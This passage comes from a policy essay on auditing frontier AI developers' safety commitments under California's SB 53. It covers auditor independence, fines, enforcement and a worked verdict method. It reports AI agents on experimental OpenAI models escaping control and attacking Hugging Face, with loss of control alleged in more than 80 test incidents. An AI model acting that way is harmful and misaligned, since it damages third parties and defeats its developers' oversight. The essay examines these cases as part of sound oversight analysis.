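The auditors' remit may also be narrow. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the White House said that the auditors would "monitor model safety", but the controls it described are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could check those controls thoroughly and never look at whether a small model got a system card or whether parental controls worked in Kenya.

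Each company is also to hire its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that this arrangement has caused recurring problems in other industries, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. They recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company and that no single client provide too much of an audit firm's income. In other fields the usual limit is 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, which may be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. When the six companies announce their auditors, it will be worth asking whether each appointment meets both recommendations.

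California lawmakers have proposed going further by stationing independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed the ASSURE Act, a bill introduced on 7 December, as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place", though he expects lawmakers to fix some technical problems in the new bill.

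### Penalties and enforcement so far

SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, Forlini reported. Gallagher thinks this does little to deter large developers, citing reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

The $1 million fine is probably too small to deter lapses in either flagship or minor releases. Delaying a flagship by even a few days could cost a large company much more than that. A minor release earns less, so the fine is larger in comparison, but the company is also less likely to get caught. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, the fine adds only $50,000 to the expected cost of a lapse, so skipping $200,000 worth of testing would still save money. More frequent random audits would raise that expected cost without increasing the fine.

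No fine under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026, including over the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-6 Astra. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident that summer, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake.

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, for roughly two and a half days. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November under older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court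 order to stop it. OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests better and adding monitoring.

The unfair competition law forbids fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges in this case that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. The court has not yet ruled, but if it accepts that argument, a company could also face a penalty for breaking a public safety promise that no AI law required.

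The dispute also shows how hard it can be to get records, even for a government. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27, or about a third. The state says its subpoenas produced mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if an attorney general with subpoena power has this much trouble getting records about an attack that made headlines around the world, a researcher asking about a translation model in Chile is unlikely to get much.

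*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later rules. It recommends that California strengthen its system for assessing developers and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. California still has to make some basic choices, such as which companies the policy should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The level of detail will largely determine how much an auditor can check, because a vague framework leaves little to compare with the records.

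### Five questions for reaching a verdict

Once the checker has whatever records are available, five questions lead to a verdict:

1. Did the promise cover the deployment?
2. Did the developer do what it promised?
3. If not, does the promise allow exemptions, and did the developer document a reasonable one before the release?
4. How serious was the lapse?
5. Did the developer correct it?

Suppose an invented developer, Northlight, has promised this: "Before we release a new model, we will test its hacking ability, unless our safety committee has recorded why an earlier test is enough." On 4 May it releases Northlight Mini, a small programming model, to API customers in Chile. The verdict depends on what the auditor finds:

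| Question | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Covered? | Mini is an existing model with a new name | Not covered |
| Duty met? | Northlight tested the released version on 28 April | Met |
| Exemption? | No test of Mini, but a committee note from 30 April explains that it is a compressed copy of a stronger model that passed in March | Not covered, because of a valid exemption |
| How serious? | No exemption; a late test on 11 May finds very little hacking ability | Not met: minor breach |
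| Corrected? | The late test finds dangerous hacking ability, and Northlight withdraws Mini that day, tells its customers and checks its other releases | Not met: serious breach, corrected |
| Corrected? | The late test finds the same ability, but Northlight leaves Mini on sale | Not met: serious breach, uncorrected |

If Northlight had no record of a test and wouldn't discuss it, an outsider would have to answer "cannot tell".

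Exemptions give a developer the most room to excuse itself. The committee's note counts because the promise allows exemptions, the committee wrote the note before the release, and the reason it gives is about hacking. A note from 12 May would be too late. A note from 30 April that said "few people will use Mini" would also fail, since one capable attacker with an API account might be enough to cause serious harm. The number of users could be a good reason if, for example, the promise were about emotional dependence and only ten trained testers used the product.

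If a promise has no exemption clause, a good reason for breaking it can make the breach less serious, but the promise still can't be rated "met". Otherwise every promise would have an unwritten exception for cases where the developer thought it knew better.

What happens after a broken promise depends partly on luck, so the checker should judge how serious it was by what the developer knew at the time as well as by the outcome. Northlight didn't know whether Mini was dangerous when it released the model without a test, so the harmless result on 11 May came too late to justify the decision. The checker should also consider how many people could use the model, how long the lapse lasted and whether anyone inside the company had objected. I would treat a knowing decision to skip a test as more serious than an oversight, even if both models turned out to be harmless.

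Only the first three questions affect the share of promises kept. Northlight broke its promise in each of the last three rows, and a quick correction doesn't change that. The checker should report corrections separately, because a company that finds and fixes its own lapses is safer to deal with than one that waits until a newspaper reports them.

Northlight should be able to reply before the verdict is final. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and have their objections recorded at set points in an audit. A company might, for instance, find a missing test result under an old project name. It should not be able to negotiate the wording of the verdict.

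### Do self-written standards make audits too easy?

Gallagher argues that an audit achieves little if the developer's commitments are too easy to meet. She thinks Anthropic designed its Frontier Compliance Framework to be easy to comply with, so an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it.

She points to accounting as an alternative. An expert non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules that auditors apply to American companies, so the companies don't write their own. A federal regulator supervises the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would decide what results it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods.

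An audit against a weak standard can still catch violations, because developers sometimes break even the rules they wrote themselves. xAI chose its own limit on dishonesty and within a week released a model that exceeded it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to apply laws and good industry practice along with a company's own promises, although they acknowledge that there are no agreed detailed criteria for frontier AI yet.

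But this reply doesn't fully answer Gallagher. xAI later removed the numerical limit, so an auditor checking its next release would have had less to fault. Regular audits might encourage other companies to make their promises vaguer as well. An audit report should therefore list any changes to the framework since the last audit next to the result, so readers can tell whether the company passed because its behavior improved or because it had weakened its promises.

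Defenders of the current laws argue that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for this reason. Gallagher cites a similar argument from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI. Ball thinks SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing methods, and that technologists should take the lead. He also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so one can oppose detailed rules and still support outside audits.

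Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write technical standards, but she objects to letting the companies write them. Rules about what records to keep go out of date more slowly than rules about which methods to use. Models have improved so much that a 2024 law requiring one particular hacking test would be nearly useless today, while a law requiring developers to record which version they tested, on what date and who approved any exemption would still be useful.

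The other defence is that testing every minor release as thoroughly as a flagship would take specialists away from the models most likely to be dangerous. Auditing every release would also be expensive. At $300,000 each, AAL-1 audits of 120 deployments would cost $36 million.

This is a strong argument against equal testing, but a developer can keep its promises without testing everything equally. Northlight's committee skipped a test legitimately by writing down a sound reason, which might take an afternoon. Auditors don't need to examine every release if they can choose a few dozen at random from a complete register. But the argument doesn't justify skipping a test without recording why, because neither an auditor nor the developer's own managers could then tell a sensible decision from an oversight.
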